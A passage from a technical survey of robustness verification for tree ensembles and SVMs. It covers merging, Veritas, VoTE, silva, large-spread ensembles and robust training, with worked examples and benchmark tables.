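The fastest bound to compute ignores the edges and adds up the largest output each tree can still give. In the three-tree example, the input (0.4, 0.4) has a score of −4. With a budget of 0.1, tree 1 can only give −2, tree 2 can give +1, and tree 3 can only give 0. The total is −1, so the input is safe. With any larger budget, tree 1 can also give +1, the total rises to 2, and the answer is "unknown". These per-tree maxima certify the input only to 0.1, half the true r* of 0.2.

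A better bound uses some of the edges. It puts the trees in order and requires each chosen leaf to overlap the one chosen from the previous tree. Dynamic programming computes this in one pass by storing a value for each leaf i:

dᵢ = vᵢ + the largest dⱼ among the overlapping leaves j of the previous tree

Here vᵢ is the leaf's output. With a budget of 0.15, the leaves of tree 1 have the values −2 and +1. In tree 2, the +1 leaf overlaps only tree 1's −2 leaf, which gives −1. Tree 2's −2 leaf overlaps both leaves of tree 1, and adding the larger value, +1, also gives −1. Tree 3 adds 0, so the bound is −1, which certifies the input.

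The bound depends on the order of the trees. Tree 3's leaf overlaps both of the incompatible +1 leaves, so placing tree 3 between the other two gives a bound of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, no better than summing the per-tree maxima.

Merging handles incompatible leaves more thoroughly. It lists every overlapping combination of leaves within a group of trees and treats each combination as a single leaf. Merging trees 1 and 2 gives three combinations:

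| Outputs of trees 1 and 2 | Shared box | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and +1 | x₁ ≤ 0.3 | −1 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.3 < x₁ ≤ 0.5 | −4 |
| +1 and −2 | x₁ > 0.5 | −1 |

The merged pair can give at most −1, and tree 3 gives 0 until the budget exceeds 0.2. Merging therefore certifies the input up to 0.2, the true r*. Merging trees 1 and 3 instead would not have helped.

The overlap of several boxes is also a box, so the program can merge the groups again. It can stop after any round and apply either of the other two bounds to the groups. If it continues until one group remains, the answer is exact, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. With eight reachable leaves per tree, two trees have up to 64 combinations, four have up to 4,096, and eight have up to almost 17 million.

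### How close the bounds come

Chen and colleagues tested merging on boosted ensembles trained in the ordinary way, using per-tree maxima on the merged groups. The table gives average certified L∞ distances as percentages of the average r*. The linear relaxation is the MILP without its whole-number requirement.

| Dataset | Linear relaxation | Merging | Exact time | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
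| breast-cancer | 30% | 99% | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes | 31% | 86% | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 27% | 87% | 4.64 s | 0.101 s |
| webspam | 26% | 66% | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 28% | 81% | 23.0 s | 0.585 s |
| covtype | 18% | 79% | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 86% | 19 min | 11.8 s |
| MNIST, ten classes | 27% | 100% | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| HIGGS | 13% | 79% | 68 min | 1.29 s |

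Merging was between 3.4 and about 3,000 times as fast as the exact program. (The paper prints a speed-up of 4.6 for ijcnn1, but its reported running times imply 46.) The linear relaxation gave much weaker bounds and still took 50 minutes per input on HIGGS.

The percentages in the last four rows are less reliable because the exact averages there cover only 50 inputs, while the merging averages cover 500. The 100% for MNIST therefore does not mean that merging found r* for every image.

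Adding dynamic programming improved the bounds slightly but often took much longer. On HIGGS, the certified distance rose from 0.0022 to 0.0023, while the time rose from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On ijcnn1, however, dynamic programming with fewer rounds of merging gave a tighter bound in less time.

Merging also worked well on ensembles trained to resist attack. For one such MNIST model with 200 trees, Chen and colleagues verified 78% of the test images at an L∞ budget of 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP. The model classified 98% of unaltered images correctly, so about 20% were classified correctly but not certified, though some of those may have been safe.

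### Veritas: searching for the highest score

Merging spends much of its time on combinations that can't produce a high score. Veritas, the search by Devos and colleagues that also serves as an attack, examines the most promising combinations first. It chooses leaves one tree at a time and ranks partial choices by g + h, where g is the sum of the outputs chosen so far and h is the sum of the largest output each remaining tree can still give inside the shared box.

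For the three-tree example with a budget of 0.25:

1. Before any choice, the highest conceivable score is 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5.
2. Choosing −2 in tree 1 still allows +1 in tree 2 and +1.5 in tree 3, for a total of 0.5. Choosing +1 in tree 1 forces tree 2 to give −2, so the total is again 0.5.
3. Continue from the first choice. In tree 2, +1 keeps the total at 0.5, while −2 lowers it to −2.5.
4. Choosing +1.5 in tree 3 completes the combination, with a score of 0.5. The input (0.3, 0.61) lies in the shared box and is an adversarial example.

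No unfinished choice can exceed 0.5, so this is the exact maximum. With a budget of 0.15, both totals in step 2 are −1, and the input is certified after one step.

Veritas uses A* search, a method common in route planning. Its heuristic h never underestimates what the remaining trees can add, so the best total among the unfinished choices is always an upper bound on the score. Veritas can therefore stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

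Veritas runs a second search to find complete combinations sooner. It ranks choices by g + w·h, with w between 0 and 1, and a smaller w favours choices that are nearly complete. The score of each complete combination is a lower bound on the highest score, and a combination that scores above zero is also an attack. Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is at most the score found divided by w, but this fails for negative scores. If the maximum is −1 and the search finds it with w = 0.5, the formula gives an upper bound of −2, which is below the maximum. The upper bound from the first search also holds for negative scores, and Devos and colleagues prefer it anyway because it usually converges faster.

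They compared Veritas with merging and with the exact program, again on boosted trees under L∞. The bounds are shown as percentages of r*.

| Dataset | Merging | Veritas | Merging time | Veritas time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 56.9% | 99.2% | 2.88 s | 0.505 s | 37.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 90.8% | 0.253 s | 6.47 s | 85.2 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2.87 s | 1.45 s | 44 min |
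| ijcnn1 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.82 s | 0.33 s | 9.31 s |
| MNIST, ten classes | 83.5% | 85.5% | 4.26 s | 2.21 s | 30.2 s |
| webspam | 68.5% | 94.7% | 1.17 s | 1.34 s | 36.2 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.071 s | 1.6 s | 0.66 s |

Veritas gave a tighter average bound than merging on every dataset and was faster on four of the seven. Merging did worse on covtype and HIGGS than in Chen and colleagues' tests. The ensembles in both sets of tests had the same number and depth of trees, but Devos and colleagues tuned the learning rate, so the models were different.

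The time and memory that merging needs are also hard to control. On ten covtype inputs, two rounds took 0.43 seconds on average and three rounds took 11 seconds. A fourth round ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes without producing a result. Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes in the main comparison.

A tighter bound on the score does not always increase the certified distance. In Devos and colleagues' earlier experiments on a smaller MNIST model, Veritas produced a tighter score bound than merging in all 12,600 comparisons, but the certified distance improved in only 15.5% of the searches. In 99% of the searches, Veritas also found an attack just beyond the certified distance, which proved that its answer was exact.

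The MILP solver also keeps upper and lower bounds as it runs, but they are of little use until it has almost finished. Stopping every run once the two bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes out of 114 hours.

### More than two classes

With several classes, these methods compare the predicted class with one rival class at a time, as the MILP does, and keep the smallest certified distance. Chen and colleagues combine the trees of both classes and reverse the sign of the predicted class's outputs, so that a positive total means the rival scores higher. Comparing pairs is correct if the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong prediction, because only one rival has to overtake the predicted class.

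Checking pairs of classes separately can fail for a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the attacker's chosen class beats all the others at the same input. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives an example with three classes. One input produces the totals 15, 6 and 18, and another produces 16, 20 and 8. The first class beats the second at one input and the third at the other, but no input makes it beat both. A verifier that checks each pair separately would wrongly conclude that the attack is possible.

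On benchmark datasets, the pairwise approach gave incorrect results 7% to 30% of the time. These errors make the model look easier to attack than it is, so they do not produce false certificates. The 2024 version of Veritas avoids them by tracking all the classes together. For each partial choice, it takes the highest total the target class can still reach and subtracts the strongest rival's total, assuming each rival gets the lowest outputs still available.

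### VoTE and silva

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's VoTE originally listed every region of the input space with its output, which was practical only for data with few features. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, later combined this with the bound from per-tree maxima and minima:

1. Add up the lowest and highest reachable outputs of the trees to get a range of scores.
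2. If the range proves that the class stays the same, return "pass". If it proves that the class changes, return "fail".
3. Otherwise, pick a tree, split the region along that tree's leaf boxes, and repeat for each piece.

With a budget of 0.15, the three-tree example's score is bounded between −4 and 2, a range too wide to certify the input. Splitting along tree 1 gives one piece with scores from −4 to −1 and another with a score of −1. Scores in both pieces are negative, so the input is certified. On one random forest of 50 trees, with changes limited to small windows of the image, splitting only where necessary cut the verification time from 21,041 seconds to 91.

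In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) built silva, a counterpart for trees to the SVM verifier SAVer, on the same splitting idea. They prove that silva is complete, because boxes represent threshold tests exactly. When silva finds an attack, it returns a box of adversarial examples.

The tools silva and VoTE treat ties differently. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, changing the pixels of a handwritten 7 by at most one grey level gives the classes 2 and 7 equal scores. The prediction in silva is then the set {2, 7}, which differs from {7}, so the image is classed as not robust. VoTE assigns exactly one class to every input, so its result depends on which class the model's tie-breaking rule selects. Certificates from silva are safer because they hold under any tie-breaking rule.

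Ranzato and Zanella found that silva was faster than VoTE on the larger ensembles that both tools could finish analyzing. For a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 10, silva took 147 seconds and VoTE took 974. But the tools ran on separately trained models, and the certified percentages differed by up to 3.6 points for reasons Ranzato and Zanella could not explain.

Tree ensembles with the same number and depth of trees can differ greatly in how many images a verifier certifies and how long it takes. For boosted ensembles of 50 trees with depth 10, VoTE's developers reported that it certified 16% of MNIST images in 23,292 seconds, while in Ranzato and Zanella's test it certified 92.4% in 5 seconds. Both tests allowed perturbations of up to one grey level, and the models had almost equal accuracy, at 95.7% and 95.3% respectively.

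In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) repeated the comparison on identical models, limiting both tools to 60 seconds per image.

| Model | silva time | VoTE time | silva memory | VoTE memory | silva undecided | VoTE undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51 GB | 0.13 GB | 33 | 20 |
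| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51 GB | 0.07 GB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9.6 GB | 0.16 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 35 GB | 0.23 GB | 73 | 68 |

VoTE was now somewhat faster. It needed far less memory because it finishes one piece before moving to the next, so the number of pieces it must store grows only with the number of trees. Wherever the tools left the same number of images undecided, they also certified the same number, so their different treatment of ties did not visibly affect the totals.

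Neither tool estimates r* directly, and Devos and colleagues left both out of their comparison because the published tests use such small budgets. One grey level is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas merging verified the robustly trained MNIST model at 0.2.

### Newer verifiers

In *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models*, Matsunaga and Yoshimura (2024) rigorously check whether an ensemble has an expected property, then summarise the results. The summary helps when a search finds too many violations to read through.

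*VARF* verifies random forests with an SMT solver and uses a minimal unsatisfiable core to explain why a given input is robust. Such a core is a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied, but could be if any one were removed. In the three-tree example with a budget of 0.15, the proof does not need the limit on x₁, because trees 1 and 2 together give at most −1 for every value of x₁. The class therefore stays the same as long as x₂ remains at or below 0.6. The core would include the limit on x₂ but not the one on x₁.

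Other new work uses verification for different properties. Naik and colleagues quantify an ensemble's sensitivity, and Kumar checks whether a model obeys physical specifications.

### Choosing a verifier

To measure robust accuracy at a fixed L∞ budget, it makes sense to start with the cheapest method and pass on only the inputs that it leaves undecided:

1. Compute the per-tree maxima for every correctly classified input, and certify those whose total cannot change the class.
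2. Run a fast attack on the rest, and check each adversarial example on the deployed model.
3. Run Veritas on the inputs that remain, for perhaps ten seconds each.
4. Give any that are still undecided to the MILP solver, with a longer limit.

The exact program is worth trying first, because solvers have improved. On the 1,000-tree model for telling 2s from 6s, it was faster on average than Veritas. Otherwise, Veritas with a binary search is the best starting point among the published methods for estimating r*.

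VoTE suits small budgets and moderately sized ensembles, particularly on a machine with many processor cores and little memory. For L1 or L2, the MILP is the exact option, and Devos and colleagues cite an extension of merging to other distances. Like the MILP, Veritas can enforce rules that link features, if a program can recognise when a partial choice of leaves already makes the rules impossible to satisfy.

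If the perturbation budget has not been chosen, a smaller forest may be enough to choose it. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that, once the forest was large enough, the number of trees had little effect on the budget at which a tenth of the correctly classified inputs became vulnerable. Searching for that budget with a tenth of the trees was 10 to more than 1,000 times as efficient, but the depth had to stay close to that of the final model.

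If the model has not yet been trained, another option is to restrict the ensemble's structure so that exact verification takes polynomial time, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues do in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*.

### Reporting timeouts and "unknown" answers

Suppose a model classifies 190 of 200 test inputs correctly. A verifier certifies 150 of those, finds attacks on 25 and leaves 15 undecided. The robust accuracy is between 75% and 82.5%, depending on how many of the 15 are safe. Reporting only the lower figure is sound but hides how much of the shortfall is due to the verifier leaving inputs undecided. Reporting 150 out of the 175 decided inputs, or 86%, is wrong because it leaves out the misclassified inputs and assumes that the undecided ones resemble the rest.

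Ranzato and Zanella report such ranges. With a limit of one second per image, they give the stability of one random forest as 35.1% ± 1.7%, meaning it lies between 33.4% and 36.8%. More computing time would narrow this range, but more test images would not, because it comes from the time limit and is not a statistical margin of error.

An "unknown" from an incomplete method should be counted as undecided, along with timeouts. A longer time limit may resolve a timeout, but it won't change a bound computed from per-tree maxima.

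Average distances need similar care when the verifier has only bounded r* for some inputs. Suppose r* is 0.1 for one input, 0.2 for a second, and somewhere between 0.05 and 0.4 for a third. The average is then between 0.117 and 0.233. Dropping the third input would give 0.15, but the results don't justify reporting that as the average for all three.

Running times often vary widely between inputs. In one of VoTE's tests, a single image accounted for 34% of the total time. Merging took an average of 2.88 seconds per covtype input, with a standard deviation of 32.2 seconds, so a few inputs must have taken far longer than the rest. The median and maximum are more informative than the mean alone.

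Total running time can also depend heavily on the time limit. VoTE spent 7,860 seconds on the forest of 75 trees and left 84 images undecided. At 60 seconds each, those images took 5,040 seconds, nearly two-thirds of the total. Solver competitions often use the PAR-2 score, which counts each timeout as twice the limit. If nine queries take 2 seconds each and the tenth times out at 60 seconds, the score is (18 + 120)/10 = 13.8 seconds.

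Running VoTE on 32 cores made it 26.5 times as fast on the same forest, but 11 more images timed out. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspect that the parallel processes slowed one another down. A report should therefore state the number of cores, as well as the time limit, the solver version and the treatment of ties.

Leaving out whole models can bias a comparison even more than leaving out single inputs. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* gave each training method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification. Its results for the larger datasets omit the methods that could not finish in that time. The remaining methods were quick enough to train and verify, but they are not necessarily the most robust.

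## Tree ensembles restricted so that exact verification is fast

Verifying a tree ensemble is hard because trees that test the same feature can conflict, as trees 1 and 2 do in the three-tree example. Restricting the trees' depth or their thresholds can remove these conflicts or make them easy to handle.

### Trees with one split

In an ensemble of one-split trees, each tree's output depends on a single feature. The score is therefore a sum of separate parts, one per feature. An L∞ budget also treats features separately, because moving one feature leaves the limits on the others unchanged. Andriushchenko and Hein use this to find the worst score exactly:

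1. Group the trees by the feature they test.
2. For each feature, sort the thresholds that lie within ε of the input's value. They cut the permitted range into intervals on which the group's total output is constant.
3. Find the interval whose total most favours the wrong class.
4. Add up these totals. The input is robust if the sum still gives the correct class.

The three-tree example is such an ensemble. Trees 1 and 2 together give −1 for x₁ up to 0.3, −4 between 0.3 and 0.5, and −1 above 0.5. Tree 3 gives 0 for x₂ up to 0.6 and 1.5 above 0.6. For the input (0.4, 0.4) and a budget of 0.15, the highest reachable score is −1 + 0 = −1, so the input is robust. With a budget of 0.25, the highest reachable score is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so an attack exists.

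For T trees, the check takes O(T log T) time, mostly for sorting. To find r*, Andriushchenko and Hein repeat the check for each distance between the input and a threshold, in increasing order, until the class changes. Here a budget of 0.1 gives −1 and 0.2 gives 0.5, so r* is 0.2. A binary search over the sorted distances would need only about ten checks for 1,000 trees. For a threshold below the input, their formula for the trial budget subtracts a tiny extra step that it should add, so the trial stops just short of the threshold.

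But one-split trees can't represent interactions between features. A lender might want a large loan to count against applicants only if their income is low, but a one-split ensemble has to apply the same penalty at every income. The table compares one-split trees with trees of depth 4. The first two columns of results give the error on unaltered inputs after ordinary training. The last two give the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, after training for robustness.

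| Dataset | L∞ budget | Error, one split | Error, depth 4 | Robust error, one split | Robust error, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7% | 22.7% | 31.8% | 35.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7% | 3.4% | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
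| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, 100 against roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Traffic signs, 30 against 70 | 8/255 | 11.3% | 14.2% | 27.6% | 20.9% |

The deeper trees had lower error on seven of the eight datasets and lower robust error on seven. After robust training, they were nearly as easy to verify, because the quick bound from per-tree maxima was within 0.5 percentage points of their exact robust error.

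### Why the distance matters

Even ensembles of one-split trees can be hard to verify under distances other than L∞. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, credit Wang and colleagues (2020) with showing that the NP-completeness result largely extends to these ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues also describe the result as holding for every Lp distance, which is too broad because the method above runs in polynomial time for L∞.

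The L0 case is easy as well. For each feature, the verifier finds the value that raises the wrong class's score most, then changes the features with the largest gains. In the example, changing x₁ gains 3 and changing x₂ gains 1.5. The score starts at −4, so the attacker needs both changes and r* is 2.

Under L1, the attacker has to divide one budget among all the features. In their later work on boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues show that this can be as hard as the Subset Sum problem. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number has its own feature, which starts just above 0, and a tree that outputs the number once the feature passes it. Moving a feature past 8 uses almost 8 of the budget and adds 8 to the score. If the target is both the score at which the class changes and the attacker's budget, the attacker needs numbers that add up to exactly 11, in this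 case 3 and 8. With a target of 10, no attack exists because none of the numbers add up to 10.

For L2, the thresholds and the budget should be the square roots of these numbers, suitably rounded. The published proof instead raises them to a power, which does not produce the required sum.

### Keeping thresholds far apart

Exact verification can be fast for trees with several splits if their thresholds are spaced far enough apart. An ensemble is large-spread for a budget ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

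An example adapted from Calzavara and colleagues shows the kind of conflict between trees that the rule prevents. Three trees test x₁ at thresholds 10, 12 and 17, an input has x₁ = 11, and the attacker's budget is 2. The attacker can flip the first tree's vote by lowering x₁ to 10, or the second tree's by raising x₁ above 12, but not both. The thresholds at 12 and 17 cannot cause such a conflict, because they are 5 apart and no input is within 2 of both.

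In a large-spread ensemble, the range from x − ε to x + ε for any feature never contains thresholds from two trees, so changing a feature within that range can affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and the attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

If the trees decide by majority vote, this gives a simple exact algorithm:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class. One pass through the tree is enough. The cost is 0 if the tree already votes wrongly.
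2. Sort the costs.
3. For an odd number of trees, m, take the (m + 1)/2 lowest costs.
4. Combine them by taking the largest for L∞, the sum for L0 or L1, or the square root of the sum of squares for L2. The input is robust if the result exceeds ε.

Suppose five trees all classify an input correctly, and the smallest perturbations that flip them have sizes 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If each perturbation changes a single feature, its size is the same under every distance except L0. The attacker must flip three trees to change the majority vote, and the easiest three require perturbations of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Then r* is 0.2 in L∞, 0.45 in L1 and about 0.27 in L2.

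The L∞ value holds only if all the gaps are larger than 0.4, and the L1 value only if they are larger than 0.9. If the smallest gap were 0.5, the L∞ value would still be exact, but the algorithm could certify the input only for L1 budgets below 0.25, because with a larger budget one change to a shared feature might flip two trees.

The algorithm takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes. L0 attacks require a stricter rule, that no two trees share a feature, because the attacker can change a feature by any amount.

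### Training for a majority vote

Picking suitable trees from an ordinary random forest did not work. In preliminary tests, any two trees already broke the spacing rule, because they reused the same important features and often the same thresholds. The training procedure therefore moves thresholds as well:

1. Train a random forest with several times as many trees as needed, and keep one at random.
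2. Find the remaining tree with the fewest features that conflict with the trees already kept.
3. Push each conflicting pair of thresholds apart by random amounts. Repeat if this creates new conflicts.
4. Keep the tree if all the conflicts disappear within a set number of rounds, and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2 until there are enough trees.

For larger ensembles, the procedure first divides the features into groups and trains a smaller ensemble on each group. Trees from different groups cannot conflict, but each tree can use only some of the features.

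The table shows results for 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest L∞ budget tested on each dataset. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and all the tasks have two classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
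| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The restriction worked well on the images but lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on the two security datasets. On webspam, it raised robust accuracy by only one point. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread models relied less on some numerical features important to the ordinary ones. On REWEMA, the large-spread models relied more on categorical features, which small changes rarely affect.

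Verifying the large-spread MNIST model on the whole test set took 129 seconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory. On the ordinary forest, silva took 14,448 seconds with a limit of 60 seconds per image and left 190 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided. Training large-spread models took longer than training ordinary forests, up to about half an hour on webspam.

### Boosted ensembles

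In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues extend the method to boosted trees, which add scores instead of casting equal votes. Under L∞, the attacker can choose the best reachable leaf in each tree independently in these restricted ensembles. The sum of the per-tree maxima is therefore the exact worst-case score, whereas for ordinary ensembles it is only a bound. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

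Under L1, the attacker has to weigh each tree's gain against its cost. Suppose an input scores −1, the L1 budget is 0.3, and attacks on three trees have these effects:

- Tree A costs 0.1 and raises the score by 0.4.
- Tree B costs 0.2 and raises it by 0.7.
- Tree C costs 0.3 and raises it by 0.9.

Attacking C, which has the largest gain, leaves the score at −0.1. Attacking A and B costs the same and raises it to 0.1, which changes the class. Dynamic programming finds the best combination by adding one tree at a time and recording the highest gain for each budget:

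| Trees considered | Budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The entry 1.1 is B's gain of 0.7 plus the 0.4 already achieved with a budget of 0.1. If a tree has several useful leaves, the program tries each but uses at most one.

The number of columns depends on the precision of the costs, and each extra decimal place multiplies it by ten. Rounding the costs down and the budget up keeps the table small and the certificates valid, though some robust inputs may then not be certified. An exact polynomial-time method for every case is unlikely, because the Subset Sum ensemble is large-spread.

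Calzavara and colleagues state that the L0 case is NP-hard too, but their proof represents each number with as many features as its value, so the construction can be exponentially large. Their own L0 algorithm takes polynomial time because its table needs at most one column per feature, plus one for zero.

| Ensemble | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
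| One-split trees, added scores | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, added scores | linear | polynomial | NP-hard, but fast for costs with few decimals |

Training is simpler than for the voted ensembles. A modified version of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, records every threshold it uses and prevents later trees from using any that are too close to a recorded one. Each new tree can therefore compensate for the restriction as it learns. Training may stop early if no usable thresholds remain.

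The next table gives results at the largest budget for each distance. The times are for 500 inputs, using silva for L∞ and a MILP solver for L0 and L1 on ordinary ensembles of the same size. A dash means the solver left too many inputs undecided to give a useful estimate.

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread | Time, ordinary | Time, large-spread |
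|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% | 23 s | 1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% | 39 s | 4 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L∞, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% | 3 s | 3 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L0, 3 | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% | 23 s | 1 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | L1, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% | 46 s | 4 s |
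| webspam | L∞, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| webspam | L0, 3 | 99% | 96% | – | 79% | 902 s | 2 s |
| webspam | L1, 0.004 | 99% | 96% | – | 89% | 424 s | 5 s |

Accuracy fell by at most three points. The robustness gains are less certain than the speed gains. Robustness is clearly better than the ordinary model's only on MNIST under L∞ and L0, and it is six points worse on Fashion-MNIST under L1. In the other L∞ rows, the ordinary model might be just as robust, but silva left too many inputs undecided to tell. The speed-up over the best available verifier is also unknown, because the tests did not include Veritas.

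Boosting removed most of the accuracy loss seen with majority voting. With 101 trees on webspam and an L∞ budget of 0.0006, the boosted model had 97% accuracy and 96% robust accuracy, compared with 85% and 82% for the voted model.

### Smoothing one-split ensembles

Randomized smoothing turns a model into a new one that predicts the class the original would choose most often when random noise changes the input. If the noise in each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the more likely of two classes has probability p, then no change with an L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

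For a neural network, p must be estimated by sampling. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.997, which limits the certified distance to about 2.75σ. Horváth and colleagues (2022) developed a version with deterministic guarantees for tree-based models, though Calzavara and colleagues point out that it supports only one-split trees.

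One-split trees allow an exact calculation because independent noise makes the features' contributions independent too. Take three trees that vote on different features, each with its threshold one standard deviation from the input. Each votes correctly with probability 0.841, so the majority is correct with probability

0.841³ + 3 × 0.841² × 0.159 ≈ 0.932

This certifies an L2 distance of about 1.49σ without any sampling. For a larger ensemble, a program can add one feature at a time and update the probability of each possible total. Rounding the trees' outputs to a fixed grid keeps the number of totals manageable. The calculation fails for deeper trees because a leaf can depend on several features at once.

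The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so that is the model to deploy, and the noise may reduce its accuracy.

### When a restriction is worth accepting

A large-spread ensemble allows fast exact verification only up to the budget chosen before training. A larger budget requires retraining with wider gaps between different trees' thresholds, so fewer trees can use the same feature. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can have thresholds for an L∞ budget of 0.015, and at most three for a budget of 0.2. The image and webspam tests used L∞ budgets of 0.03 or less, so they don't show how much accuracy an ensemble trained for a budget of 0.2 would keep.

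For small perturbation budgets, a boosted large-spread ensemble is a good choice for verifying many thousands of inputs or comparing the exact robustness of many candidate models during tuning. On a Twitter dataset with 63,401 test links, checking bounds on the score change took at most 12 seconds, and the restriction reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. There is little reason to restrict an ordinary ensemble if Veritas or a MILP solver already settles nearly every test input for it.

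Majority voting is worth considering mainly for exact L1 or L2 results when rounding the costs would be too crude. One-split trees are harder to justify on accuracy, but they suit problems where the features act separately or the user needs a deterministic smoothing certificate.

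## Training support vector machines and tree ensembles to resist attack

Spacing thresholds apart makes an ensemble easy to verify, but not necessarily hard to attack. Robust training aims to make models harder to attack. It minimises the errors an attacker could cause by moving the training points, rather than the errors on the original points. A program can compute this worst case exactly for a linear SVM or a single split in a tree, but kernel SVMs and whole ensembles usually need approximations.

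### Regularisation in SVMs

Ordinary SVM training already offers some protection. It minimises

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The sum is the hinge loss, which penalises every training point that scores below 1 on its correct side. The term c‖w‖ is the regularisation. It keeps the weights small, and c sets its strength. (Most programs use ‖w‖² instead, which leads to the same models at a different c.)

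Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that training a support vector machine with regularisation is equivalent to training it without regularisation against an attacker who moves the training points and has a single budget, c, to divide among them.

For example, a linear classifier with one feature, a weight of 2 and b = 0 gives the training points −1 (class −1), 1 (class +1) and 1.5 (class −1) scores of −2, 2 and 3. Only the third point has any loss, which is 4. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 does best to move it to 1.6, which raises its loss by c‖w‖ = 0.2, to 4.2.

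The equivalence holds only when no hyperplane separates the two classes. Every candidate model then has a point on the wrong side, and moving that point further in the wrong direction adds to the loss. Without the point at 1.5, the same attacker adds no loss, because moving the point at 1 to 0.9 still leaves a score of 1.8. For separable data, c‖w‖ is therefore only an upper bound on the loss an attacker can add.

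The norm used to penalise the weights must also be the one paired with the attacker's distance in the formula for r*. Training protects against L∞ changes by penalising the sum of the absolute weights, not their L2 length.

A shared budget is much weaker than an evasion attack. With 10,000 training points and c = 1, the attacker can move one point by 1 or every point by 0.0001, whereas evasion attackers can each move their own input by ε. Training a linear SVM against separate budgets is still easy, because each point's worst-case loss has a formula:

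max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖q)

Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each point too pessimistic for noise, because noise rarely has the worst possible effect on every point at once, but this objection does not apply to deliberate evasion.

### Why protection in feature space can be loose

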